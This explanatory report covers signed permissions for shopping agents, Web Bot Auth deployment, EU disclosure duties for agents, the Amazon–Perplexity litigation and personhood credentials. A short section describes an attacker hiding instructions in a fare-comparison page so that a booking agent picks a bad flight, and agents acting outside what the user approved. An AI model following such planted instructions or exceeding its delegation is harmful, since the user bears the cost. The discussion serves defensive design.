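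Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. It applies delegation credentials to shopping and calls them mandates. The original design has three:

- An intent mandate records what the user wants and the limits on the purchase, so that an agent can buy something while the user is away.
- A cart mandate records the exact items and price, and the user approves it before the agent pays.
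- A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part, and whether the user was present.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced the following month, starts from the agent's identity. A Visa-approved agent signs its requests to a merchant, and a tag in the signature shows whether it is browsing or paying. The agent can also send information that helps the merchant recognise an existing customer. Rijo reports that Visa's protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay use the same foundation as Web Bot Auth. Visa's signature mainly helps a merchant decide whether to deal with an agent, while an AP2 mandate is evidence of what the user agreed to.

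### One ticket from permission to receipt

Suppose the traveller tries again to fly to San José in Costa Rica, this time with signed permissions. The example combines parts of several proposals because no single standard covers every step.

The traveller asks her assistant for one economy ticket for no more than $600, and says the offer must be settled by Friday. The assistant fills in a form with the destination's airport code (SJO), the price limit and the deadline. She approves the form, and her phone signs it. The assistant then gives the booking agent a signed permission with the same destination and deadline but a limit of $580, because the assistant's operator charges a $20 fee.

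The booking agent finds a flight and sends the airline a signed request and both permissions. The airline replies with a signed offer of a seat for $540. Because the price is within the limit, the agent can accept without asking the traveller again.

Before issuing the ticket, the airline makes three checks that *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) recommends to businesses and public services. It verifies the operator's signature. It checks that the traveller hasn't cancelled the permission and that the permission covers this exact purchase. It also applies its own limits, such as asking the traveller to confirm an unusual or irreversible purchase. If the agent had asked for SJC, the airport in California, the second check would have failed.

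The card network receives the payment mandate, the bank approves the payment, and the airline sends the traveller a signed receipt. She can use the receipt to check or challenge what the agent did in her name.

| Signed item | Signer | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Traveller's phone | Someone who could unlock the phone approved the limits | Whether she read them |
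| Narrower permission | Assistant | The assistant passed on part of its authority | Whether it chose a trustworthy agent |
| Request | Booking agent | The operator's key signed this order | Whether someone had misled the agent |
| Offer | Airline | The airline offered this seat at this price | Whether another flight suited her better |
| Receipt | Airline | The airline accepted the order | Whether the purchase was what she wanted |

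The price limit can fail even if every signature is valid. Suppose the assistant sends out two booking agents and each finds a $540 ticket at a different airline. Both airlines see an unused permission for up to $580, so the traveller ends up with two tickets, for a total of $1,080. To prevent this, someone who can see both purchases, such as the bank, has to reserve the money before either sale goes through.

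*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that does this. It computes a hash of the exact transaction, reserves the amount and issues a credential that works once, for that transaction only. If the airline's confirmation gets lost and the agent orders again, the second attempt fails. The paper comes from ChainIT, which sells the system, and it describes a design but reports no trial.

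Permissions can also change while an agent is working. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may continue a delegated task after the agent that assigned it has changed its plan. If the traveller cancels her trip on Thursday, a permission that expires on Friday still looks valid, so the airline has to check whether she has withdrawn it.

### When the right agent does the wrong thing

An attacker can mislead a correctly identified agent. For example, the attacker might hide instructions in a fare-comparison page for the booking agent to choose a bad connection on a particular airline. The agent would sign the order with its own key, and the order would be within the agent's permission if the flight went to Costa Rica for less than $580. Tighter limits reduce the damage, but the traveller can't list every bad flight in advance.

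An agent can also exceed its instructions without an attacker. Blackburn and colleagues note that an agent can produce a valid signature while acting outside its delegated purpose, or on details that differ from those a person approved. The airline can catch this only if the permission includes the relevant limit in a form the airline's software can read. If a traveller asked for "nothing too early", the permission may have no field for that limit.

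Asking her to approve the exact ticket solves many of these problems but removes some of the benefit of using an agent. South expects that, as agents spread, people will face thousands of authorisation requests and start approving them by reflex. Granting broad permission in advance avoids the requests but gives the agent more authority than most tasks need.

The principal may be dishonest too. A ticket tout could give a hundred agents valid permissions to buy up the cheapest seats, and a thief could authorise purchases with a stolen card. In both cases the agents would do what their principals had asked. The signatures would help the airline link the purchases afterwards if the culprit had used the same operator or key for all of them.

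### Deployment up to December 2026

Companies started using Web Bot Auth long before the IETF adopted it. Most of these dates come from Rijo's history of the protocol:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 May 2025 | Cloudflare publishes the proposal |
| 1 July 2025 | Cloudflare accepts signatures in its programme for verified bots |
| 28 August 2025 | Cloudflare adds a category for signed agents, with OpenAI's ChatGPT agent among the first members |
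| 30 October 2025 | Cloudflare and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore publish a format for lists of signing agents |
| 4 May 2026 | Google publishes instructions for verifying its agent's signatures |
| 1 September 2026 | The IETF's working group adopts the protocol |
| About 12 October 2026 | Meta starts signing some requests |

Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines a signed agent as one that generally takes direction from end users, runs on a platform that signs its requests, and complies with Cloudflare's policy. ChatGPT's agent fits this description because OpenAI runs it but users decide what it does.

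Google calls its own signing experimental and signs only some requests. It advises websites to keep checking IP addresses by default and to treat signatures as a supplement. A website that blocked every unsigned request claiming to come from Google's agent would therefore block many genuine ones.

Shared keys are also a problem for Amazon's AgentCore, a service on which other companies run their agents. AgentCore currently signs browser traffic with its own key, so the airline can tell from the signature that the agent runs on Amazon's platform but not which company operates it. Amazon plans to offer keys for individual customers.

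Meta began signing some requests from its Muse assistant and one of its crawlers without announcing it. Jérôme Segura, a researcher at the bot-detection company DataDome, noticed the signatures. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) quotes him as seeing only "a relatively small number" of signed requests from Meta, so DataDome still needs fingerprinting to recognise the rest.

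The share of all agent traffic that carries a signature is unknown. Segura gave no percentage, and Meunier and Major say only that most web requests are unsigned. The number of companies that have started signing is a poor measure of coverage because Google and Meta each sign only part of their traffic.

### Why operators sign more readily than photographers

Unlike a photographer, an agent's operator can benefit immediately from signing, because a signature can get the agent into a website. Suppose an airline turns away 40 of every 100 unsigned booking agents but only 5 of every 100 signed ones. An operator that starts signing can complete up to 35 more bookings per 100 attempts at that airline, even if no other operator signs.

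A presentation on Google's reCAPTCHA, a tool for telling people from bots, made a similar argument at an IETF meeting in July 2025. According to the presentation, websites associate automation with abuse, so agents are "guilty by association" and will need special treatment to succeed. Users, agent companies and websites all benefit if agents can get through.

The benefit of signing still depends on how many websites check signatures. Browserbase, which runs browsers for AI agents, compares its signed identity to a passport whose usefulness depends on how many partners accept it. Photographs had the same problem when camera makers and publishers waited for each other to adopt signing. The problem is easier to solve for agents because one company, such as Cloudflare, can start checking signatures for many websites at once.

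Some operators have no reason to sign. Loosemore points out that an agent working in the user's own browser may look like an ordinary logged-in customer, so it already has access. If the website wants to keep agents out, a signature could even make the agent easier to block. Signing therefore improves an agent's access only where websites treat signed agents better than unidentified visitors.

### Forgery and live checking

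A camera's signature supports a claim about something outside the camera, and that claim can be false even if the signature is valid. When an agent signs an order for a ticket, the signed message is the order itself rather than a description of an event, so there is no equivalent to photographing a screen. The closest equivalent to a staged photograph is a deceptive web page that leads an honest agent to sign an order it shouldn't make.

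Signing keys are usually safer with an agent's operator than in a camera. OpenAI and Google can keep theirs in their own data centres, out of reach of the people who use the agents. Young and colleagues saw the same advantage in signing generated images online. The advantage disappears if a user runs an agent on a home computer, where the user can take the key and sign anything. But that user would be signing as the operator, so the signature on a false request would still identify the person responsible.

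A dishonest operator can also get a key much more easily than a forger of photographs can. Meunier and Major insist that a missing signature is no evidence about the sender. That is reasonable while few agents sign, but if nearly all honest agents did, an unsigned one would look suspicious, just as an uncertified photograph would. Abusive operators would then register a domain and sign. A signature from an unknown domain should therefore count for little until the domain has a record of good behaviour.

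While the agent waits, the airline can request a fresh signature with a one-time number or check whether the traveller has withdrawn her permission. A reader looking at a signed photograph can't request a new signature from the camera, and the Nikon case showed that a checking tool may keep accepting a signature long after the issuer has revoked the certificate behind it.

A photograph's signature is easier to verify years later than an agent's. A trusted time-stamp can keep the photograph's signature verifiable after the certificate expires, but operators using Web Bot Auth are supposed to remove old keys from their lists. If the traveller disputes her ticket after a year, the airline may no longer be able to fetch the key that verified the order. To keep the order verifiable, the airline would have to save the key, the signed request and the permissions at the time of sale, preferably with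 a time-stamp from a third party.

### Do intermediaries become gatekeepers?

Anyone can publish a key, but websites such as airlines' have to decide which signers to trust, and few will research thousands of unfamiliar domains. They are likely to rely on a list from a company such as Cloudflare. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that Cloudflare's programme is centralised and curated. Operators have to apply, follow its policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and Cloudflare removes them from the list if they become inactive.

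A volume threshold is a serious obstacle for a small operator. A developer whose agent books flights for 20 people may sign every request correctly and still never qualify. If websites refuse the agent, it can't attract the users it needs to reach the threshold. Cloudflare, which helped write the protocol, also sells the protection the agent has to get through.

Defenders can reply that the protocol has no gatekeeper. Meunier and Major designed it to work without a prior relationship between the agent and the website, and a website can check signatures by itself. Akamai, one of Cloudflare's competitors, verifies the same signatures and lets its customers decide whether to allow, challenge, delay or block each signed bot. Other organisations could use the format for lists of signing agents to publish their own lists.

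These replies show that websites can avoid a gatekeeper, but many will keep their provider's recommended settings. The objection applies most strongly to a default that treats a correctly signed but unlisted agent like an unsigned one. A website could instead give such an agent limited access, for example to search for flights and buy one ticket, and raise the limit as the agent builds a record. This would give small operators access without requiring the airline to trust them fully from the start.

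The payment networks could become gatekeepers as well. If merchants accept only agents that Visa or Mastercard has approved, either network could shut an operator out of most online shopping by excluding it. The networks have a better claim to this role than Cloudflare, since they already handle disputed payments and carry part of the risk. But they could also use the role to favour agents that pay by card over agents that use a cheaper method.

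### Identity without intent

Reyzelman (2026) objects in *Intent, Not Identity* that an identity layer will let websites identify a visitor but not decide whether to admit it. Cloudflare agrees that identity isn't enough. It argues that there are "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans", and that websites need to understand a visitor's intent and behaviour.

An agent can sign a header stating its purpose, but a dishonest operator can sign a false purpose just as easily. Delegation credentials provide more assurance because the principal issues them and sets limits that an airline, for example, can enforce. They still don't reveal motives, since a ticket tout and an ordinary traveller can present identical permissions to buy one seat.

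A stable identity lets website owners respond to an operator's past behaviour. If an operator's agents repeatedly reserve seats and abandon them, the airline can use that identity to connect the incidents, then lower the operator's limits or block it. The operator can escape by changing its domain, but it then loses any good reputation and starts again with low limits.

This works less well when millions of people use the same agent. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how a website sees the agent but not the user behind it. If one ChatGPT user is a tout, an airline doesn't want to block all the others. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports a partial solution, a Hashed User ID that lets a website act against one account behind a shared agent. The ID could also let the website link that person's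 visits. A coalition whose members have not been named is taking the wider problem of agent identity to the IETF.

Some protections don't depend on identity or intent. Loosemore recommends spending caps, fresh confirmations, receipts and a way to undo an action, because these still work when software arrives with no evidence of who sent it. An airline that sells each customer no more than four of the cheapest seats will hinder many touts without knowing their plans. If it also lets customers cancel within a day, a traveller can get her money back for a ticket to the wrong San José, even if every signature on the order was valid.

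## Making agents declare themselves, or certifying humans instead

An agent that works in a traveller's browser has little reason to sign its requests, because the airline already takes it for an ordinary customer. A law could require such agents to declare themselves, much as European law requires AI companies to mark synthetic pictures. Websites could also ask people to prove they are human, and treat anyone who doesn't as a possible machine.

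### What European law asks of agents

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published about two weeks before that date, explicitly cover agents.

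The duty applies to an agent that can interact with its user or anyone else while it makes bookings, handles correspondence or buys things. The agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. Providers often can't predict whom an agent will meet, so the Commission wants them to build agents that identify themselves wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. An agent should also identify itself to its own user at important steps, such as asking for authorisation.

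The disclosure can be a label at the top of an email or a spoken statement at the start of a call. A notice in the terms and conditions, an invisible watermark or a vague word such as "assistant" isn't enough. Providers may omit the disclosure if the interaction is obviously with AI, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly. People who know that agents exist won't necessarily recognise one.

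Calls between machines fall outside Article 50(1) if nobody is meant to receive the output. The Commission draws a similar line for the duty to mark synthetic content under Article 50(2). Text, pictures, audio and video that an agent produces for people need a machine-readable mark, but a web request or a click in a browser does not. If EU law applied to the traveller's trip, her agents' duties would look roughly like this:

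| What the agent does | Must it disclose itself to a person? | Must the output carry a mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Emails a hotel receptionist | Yes, including whom it acts for | Yes |
| Phones a guesthouse in a synthetic voice | Yes, at the start of the call | Yes |
| Asks the traveller to approve a fare | Yes | Yes, unless it is only a few words or numbers |
| Tells another agent which dates she wants | No, if nobody is meant to read it | No |
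| Orders a ticket from the airline's software | No, if nobody is meant to read the order | No |

Article 50 requires that the receptionist be told she is writing to a machine, but not that the airline be told when a machine uses its checkout. This fits the law's purpose, which is to stop AI from deceiving people. But the purchase is the step that costs money and may need to be reversed, and the airline has to find out for itself what placed the order.

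The duty to name the principal also has a weaker legal basis than the duty to disclose AI. The European Commission summarises Article 50(1) as requiring providers to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission added the duty to name the principal because people need to know who delegated the task and who is accountable for the result. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means, so a provider could contest the added duty.

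A dishonest agent can also name a false principal. The Commission therefore wants agents to disclose their identity in a verifiable way where feasible, and suggests using the EU's Digital Identity Wallets, which can hold signed statements about who an agent is and what it may do. A signed statement makes the declaration a form of certification, because the receptionist no longer has to rely only on the agent's word.

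### What agents disclosed before the duty applied

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. For 21 of them, the researchers found no documented default disclosure, to either users or third parties, that the agent was an AI. Seven published stable identifiers that websites could check, and only one signed its requests.

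The researchers worked from public information and correspondence with developers and did not test how the agents behaved, so some agents may disclose more than their documentation suggests. Only four of the 30 companies gave substantive comments. The index also includes 13 agents that automate business tasks, some of which may rarely deal with strangers.

Article 50(1) has taken effect since then, and Google and Meta have started signing some of their agents' requests. These changes help different recipients. A signature in a request header helps a website's software, but a hotel receptionist can't see it, and a label on an email doesn't help the airline's checkout.

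### Amazon against Perplexity

A company might refuse to identify its agent to a website because the website could then block it, as a dispute between Amazon and the AI search company Perplexity shows. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

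Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, as WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) recounts. When these didn't keep the Assistant out, Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart. To win under the federal act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

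On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, though she thought it was a close question. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* says she granted it because Amazon had not authorised the access, and its customers' permission could not replace Amazon's. The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it on the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

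The appeal depended on how the Assistant works:

1. The customer's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back an instruction, such as which button to press.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the customer's browser, which sends any new request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers therefore never contacted Amazon's. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does far more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

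On 4 August three judges lifted the injunction without deciding which comparison was better. The federal act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which they read as a person or a company. They described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it might be. They concluded that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers by receiving screenshots and sending instructions, and that the customer was the one who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

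The judges were also cautious because the same act creates criminal offences, so a ruling against Perplexity might have exposed its customers to prosecution for helping it gain unlawful access. The Californian claim failed too, because liability under that law also depends on who accesses the computer or causes the access. The judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued, for example, that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for a customer.

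The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision. It argues that large companies too often use the hacking law against newcomers who make useful tools. The judges described their decision as narrow. They ruled only on who "accessed" Amazon on these facts, and at a preliminary stage. The result might be different if the maker controlled its agent more closely, or if servers contacted the shop directly. In a comment published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman quotes a footnote that leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service.

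Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left it in place on 10 September.

Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the judges. If the disputed statement concerns whether those servers contact Amazon's, the contradiction could undermine the main factual basis of the August ruling.

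Amazon had also just started blocking Meta's assistant, Muse. It complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent could not see passwords or payment methods. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

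### Will an agent declare itself if it expects to be blocked?

Perplexity had little to gain from identifying the Assistant, since Amazon had already said it would not admit it. The decision can be put as a comparison. Suppose a completed purchase is worth V to the agent's operator. A website turns away a declared agent with probability b and detects and turns away an undeclared one with probability d. An operator whose undeclared agent is caught also pays a penalty F, such as a fine or damages. Declaring is the better choice if:

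(1 − b)V > (1 − d)V − dF, or equivalently dF > (b − d)V

In the earlier example, an airline turned away 5% of signed booking agents and 40% of unsigned ones. Since b (5%) is smaller than d (40%), the operator is better off declaring even without a penalty. A shop that blocks every declared agent has b = 1. If a purchase is worth $2 to the operator and the shop catches 20% of undeclared agents, the penalty per catch has to exceed $8 before the operator will declare. If the shop catches only 5%, the penalty has to exceed $38.

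A legal duty to declare raises F, but the European duty doesn't raise it when an agent clicks through a shop and no person is meant to see its requests. Amazon's terms of service could raise F in the United States. A popup shown to Muse's users warned that access by an unauthorised agent breaks conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Customers might therefore face a claim based on those conditions, and they probably don't know what the agent puts in its request headers and can't easily change it.

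The August ruling also affects how companies build agents. WSGR Data Advisor concludes that operators should avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use. An agent that runs on the customer's computer is safer under the hacking laws than one that runs in its operator's data centre. It is also harder to recognise, because its requests come from an ordinary browser at a home internet address. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT's agent on its own computers and signs the agent's requests, could be easier to sue than a company whose agent runs unidentified in a customer's browser. The ruling may therefore discourage companies from identifying their agents, though the judges did not intend this.

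Whether websites should be able to refuse declared agents is a separate dispute. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair for a service that resells goods or takes orders under its own name, but weaker for a program that presses buttons in a customer's own account, because such a program resembles a browser or a screen reader. In his comment on McCarthy's article, Goldman accepts that website owners need some power to keep out hostile traffic, but expects them to claim more than they need. He also warns that if websites restrict access by contract, people could face legal claims for everyday browsing.

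A government that required agents to declare themselves to websites could also limit blocking. It might let a shop refuse a declared agent for abuse or security reasons, but not merely for being an agent. This would lower b and make the penalty less important. It would also take away a choice that shops have a commercial reason to defend. Amazon, for example, complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages.

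Meta's quiet test of signatures for Muse became public about three weeks after the block, but it is unclear whether the test was related to Amazon's complaint. Other websites may reward a signature even if Amazon doesn't.

### How a personhood credential works

If agents won't declare themselves, a website can certify its human visitors instead. Existing tests, such as puzzles with distorted letters or pictures of traffic lights, use tasks that machines supposedly can't do, but AI keeps getting better at them. A personhood credential relies on an earlier check, made outside the website, that the visitor is human.

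Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood Credentials*, set two requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and the person can use it without anyone being able to connect their activity on different websites. Designs vary, but a typical one works as follows:

1. The traveller proves to an issuer that she is a real person who has not enrolled before. The issuer might check a passport or scan part of her body.
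2. Her phone creates a secret number k. It sends the issuer a scrambled version, which the issuer adds to a list of enrolled people without learning k.
3. When she joins a forum, her phone combines k with the forum's address to compute a pseudonym, n = F(k, forum).
4. The phone also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here the statement is that k belongs to someone on the issuer's list and that n was computed from it correctly.
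5. The forum checks the proof and looks up whether it has seen n before.

If she tries to open a second account on the forum, her phone produces the same pseudonym, n, so the forum can refuse. If she joins an airline's loyalty scheme, the airline's address produces a different n. Even if the forum and the airline compare records, they can't tell from the pseudonyms that both belong to the same woman, and neither can the issuer.

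The limit of one credential per person applies separately to each issuer. If a forum accepts credentials from five issuers that don't share records, one person can open five accounts. This may be acceptable on a forum, where the aim is to stop one person from posing as thousands, but it would be unacceptable in an election.

The strong privacy also makes a corrupt issuer hard to catch. The issuer could add 10,000 invented people to its list, and their accounts would look the same as real ones. Websites could notice if an issuer claimed more members than there are people in its area, but they would probably miss a smaller fraud. As with signed photographs, the checker has to trust someone at the start of the chain.

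### Lent, sold and stolen credentials

A credential shows that a person once enrolled, but not that the same person is using it now. The owner may have a reason to pass it on.

Credentials make fake accounts more expensive, and how well that works depends on what an account is worth to the buyer. Suppose a propagandist wants 1,000 forum accounts and can buy credentials for $30 each. The accounts would cost $30,000, whereas without the scheme a program could open them for almost nothing. That price would stop much spam, which earns very little per account, but it wouldn't stop a ticket tout who makes $50 on each of four seats, because one credential would bring in $200.

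The buyer can also spread the cost, because one credential opens an account on every website that accepts it. A $30 credential used on 100 websites costs 30 cents per website. The privacy protection makes this worse by giving the credential a different pseudonym on each website. If a forum bans the account for spam, it can't warn an airline where the same credential is in use.

Some safeguards raise the price of a bought credential. An issuer can make credentials expire after a year, so the buyer has to find the seller again, or tie the secret to one phone, so the seller has to hand over the phone. It can also require a fresh face scan before each important use, which works well against theft. But someone who has agreed to sell can also agree to do the scans a few times a day, and people who badly need the money are the most likely to accept.

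A theft victim needs a replacement. The issuer removes the old entry from its list and enrols the victim again with a new secret, which produces new pseudonyms everywhere. But someone banned from the forum could falsely report a theft and return with a clean record. The issuer can limit how often anyone gets a replacement, but the limit would also hurt people who really do lose several phones.

Someone who lends a credential may not think of it as misuse. A man might let his son use his gaming account, or a carer might order groceries through an elderly neighbour's account. People have long shared passwords in this way. A website that requires the enrolled person to be present would exclude these users as well as fraudsters.

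### Systems in use

World, formerly Worldcoin, is the largest attempt to give people anonymous proof of personhood. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded it, and it launched in July 2023. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises and turns the pattern into a code, and the system checks that nobody has already enrolled with a matching code. The person then holds a World ID on their phone and uses zero-knowledge proofs to show websites that they are unique. By 2025, Orbs had verified more than ten million people.

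World has already had a problem with sold credentials. In 2023 a trade in verified accounts developed in China, where people without access to an Orb bought accounts opened by people in other countries. World gave cryptocurrency to most people who enrolled, which attracted members quickly but also attracted people who wanted only the payment. Ten million members is a large number for such a scheme but a small share of the people online, so a forum that admitted only World ID holders would turn away almost everyone.

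Apple introduced a more modest system, Private Access Tokens, in 2022. When a website wants evidence that a visitor isn't a bot, an iPhone can obtain a token showing that the request came from a genuine Apple device with an account in good standing. The website doesn't learn which device it was. The system reached many people without requiring a scan, but it certifies devices rather than people. One person may own several devices, and software that controls the phone's browser could present a token as easily as the owner could.

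Governments could become the main issuers, since they already check identities in person. The European Commission suggests Digital Identity Wallets for agents, but the wallets are primarily a tool for people, and EU countries are due to offer them by the end of 2026. A government that gives every citizen one wallet comes close to a limit of one per person. The wallets' design determines whether they also keep people's activity unlinkable.

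Coverage matters here for the same reason as with certified photographs. Suppose 20% of a forum's visitors are agents and 60% of its human visitors have credentials. A visitor without a credential then has a 38% chance of being an agent. If 95% of the human visitors have credentials, the chance rises to 83%, and the forum's operators will be tempted to exclude every visitor without one, including the remaining 5% of humans.

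### When a person sends an agent

Suppose the airline asks for a personhood credential at the checkout and the traveller has sent her booking agent. The airline can insist that she complete the purchase herself, in which case the agent has only saved her the search. She can also let the agent use her credential. The purchase will then appear to come from a certified human, although software is making it, and the airline can't tell whether she lent the credential to her agent or sold it to someone else.

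It would be more accurate for her to sign a statement that the agent acts for one certified person, and for the agent to present it with her pseudonym for that airline. The airline would learn that software was placing the order for a real person. All her agents would present the same pseudonym, so the airline could limit her to four cheap seats in total. The tout with a hundred agents would also get only four, unless he had bought other people's credentials. Signed requests and permissions alone can't enforce such a limit, because one person can register many accounts or keys.

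The pseudonym is suited to enforcing per-person limits, such as one vote or four tickets each. To settle a disputed payment, the airline still needs an account or a name, because it can't work out from the pseudonym whom to sue or where to send a refund.

Proof of personhood would have settled nothing in Amazon's case, because Amazon wanted to know whether a person or the Assistant was pressing the buttons. It already had its customers' names, passwords and payment cards, and had no particular reason to doubt that they were people. The appeals judges treated the customer as the one who entered the store in either case. A credential used by an agent would support the same conclusion about who is behind the visit, but it can't show whether the customer or the agent is operating the browser at that moment.

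A forum meant for conversation between people has a harder problem. A member can enrol honestly, log in personally, and then paste in a reply that a chatbot wrote, because the credential certifies only the member. To find out where the words came from, the forum would have to look for a watermark, despite the weaknesses of watermarks in short texts.

### Limits that apply to every sender

Both approaches try to sort visitors into people and machines before deciding what they may do. Spending caps, confirmations and similar limits can instead apply to everyone, since emptying an account by mistake does the same damage whether a person or an agent does it.

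A shop could let any visitor search and fill a basket, but ask for a fingerprint on the customer's own phone before charging more than $100. An agent in the browser can't supply the fingerprint, whether or not it has declared itself. The customer doesn't need a personhood credential either, because the shop only has to know that the account's owner approved this payment. A delay of a few hours before a large transfer leaves the bank also protects people from thieves, faulty agents and their own mistakes.

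Such limits would meet some of Amazon's stated concerns. If an agent chooses a poor product, a confirmation screen gives the customer a chance to notice before buying, and a right of return lets them send it back. The limits wouldn't stop an agent from storing login details. Preventing that requires a way to grant access without sharing a password. Nor would they restore the personalised shopping pages that an agent skips, but that is mainly a commercial problem for Amazon.

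Limits that apply to every customer also inconvenience honest ones. Most customers who spend more than $100 are neither thieves nor agents, but each will have to find their phone. A small travel office that books 50 seats a day will repeatedly hit a cap meant for touts. The shop can raise the cap for customers who prove who they are, which gives honest operators and businesses a reason to identify themselves without requiring every customer to do so.

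A cap's effectiveness also depends on what it counts. If the airline allows four cheap seats per account, a tout with 100 accounts can still buy 400. Counting payment cards is better because they are harder to obtain than email addresses, but some people have several. A personhood credential gives the most reliable count, so it may be worth requiring for the few purchases where one person can do harm by posing as many, but unnecessary for an ordinary ticket.

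An agent can also spend more than its user can afford while staying under every website's cap. If it spends $90 at each of 50 shops, no shop will ask for a fingerprint, but the user will owe $4,500. Each shop sees only its own sale, so the bank or card company, which sees them all, has to limit the total.

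## What each strategy reveals about people

A provenance record that lets people trace a picture or a purchase may also let them trace a person. For example, a bank that adds up an agent's purchases at 50 shops can stop the agent from overspending, but it also learns where its customer shops. Certification seems more intrusive than labelling, since a certificate needs a signer and a label only has to state that a machine made the item. Three cases can test this impression: a photographer whose camera signs her pictures, a man who uses an image generator, and the traveller who sends an agent to buy her ticket.

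### The photographer

Suppose the photographer takes a picture of police officers beating a protester and wants to publish it anonymously. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* lists details that a manifest can contain, including latitude, longitude and altitude, the date and time, the make and model of the camera and lens, and a depth map of the scene. Software often adds such details automatically. Readers usually see only a short summary, but any company that handles the file can read the full record unless someone has redacted it.

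The time and place recorded in a photograph may be enough for police to identify an unnamed photographer, if they know who was there. The World Privacy Forum quotes an election expert who tested C2PA on an observation mission and warned of "persecution through metadata", which can identify a particular phone and its owner. Unsigned photographs often contain a time and place too, but the photographer can say that someone altered them, which is harder to claim about a photograph with a valid signature.

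Early versions of C2PA's standard had fields for identifying people. Version 2.0 removed them in January 2024, so the core standard now covers how a file was made but not who made it. A month later, a separate Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) formed to develop ways of adding a name. In one of its designs, a company called an identity claims aggregator verifies a creator's social media accounts or identity documents and issues a credential for each file. This is optional for creators, but an aggregator knows which accounts belong to the same person and could keep a list of everything that person signs.

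The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which hosts CAWG, rejects the fear of surveillance. It argues that C2PA alone records only which tools someone used and when, so creators can stay completely anonymous, and that CAWG lets them decide what else to disclose. The standards do permit this, but C2PA acknowledges in its own analysis of possible harms that software may add sensitive information automatically or require it. C2PA also considers the possibility that a country issues certificates to all its citizens and makes journalists attach their identity to what they post.

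WITNESS, which once campaigned for a "Proof Mode" on every camera, has pressed these concerns from within C2PA. According to WITNESS's *Harms modelling in the C2PA*, under the coalition's guiding principles the specification must not require anyone to disclose their identity, and people must be able to remove sensitive information. Its *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (2025) concludes that standards bodies need thorough harm assessments and civil society participation.

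Good principles don't bind the companies and governments that use the standard. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* therefore works through seven scenarios of misuse. WITNESS's *Reclaiming trust together* (2026) summarises the routes to harm as regulatory misuse, architectural capture and implementation failures. A law that forces journalists to sign under their own names would be regulatory misuse, and an app that publishes locations without asking would be an implementation failure. Mahsa Alimardani asked participants at a WITNESS event to hold to the principle that "authenticity infrastructure cannot become surveillance infrastructure."

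### One key for each picture

A manifest without a name can still expose the photographer if her camera signs everything with the same key. If she posts a holiday picture under her own name and a protest picture anonymously, anyone can check that the same key signed both and conclude that the same camera took them.

The danger grows with every picture she publishes under the same key. Suppose each picture has an independent 1% chance of being connected to her by some other route. If 200 pictures share a key, the chance that at least one is connected to her is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, and the key then connects her to all the others. With a separate key for each picture, the risk to the protest picture stays at 1%.

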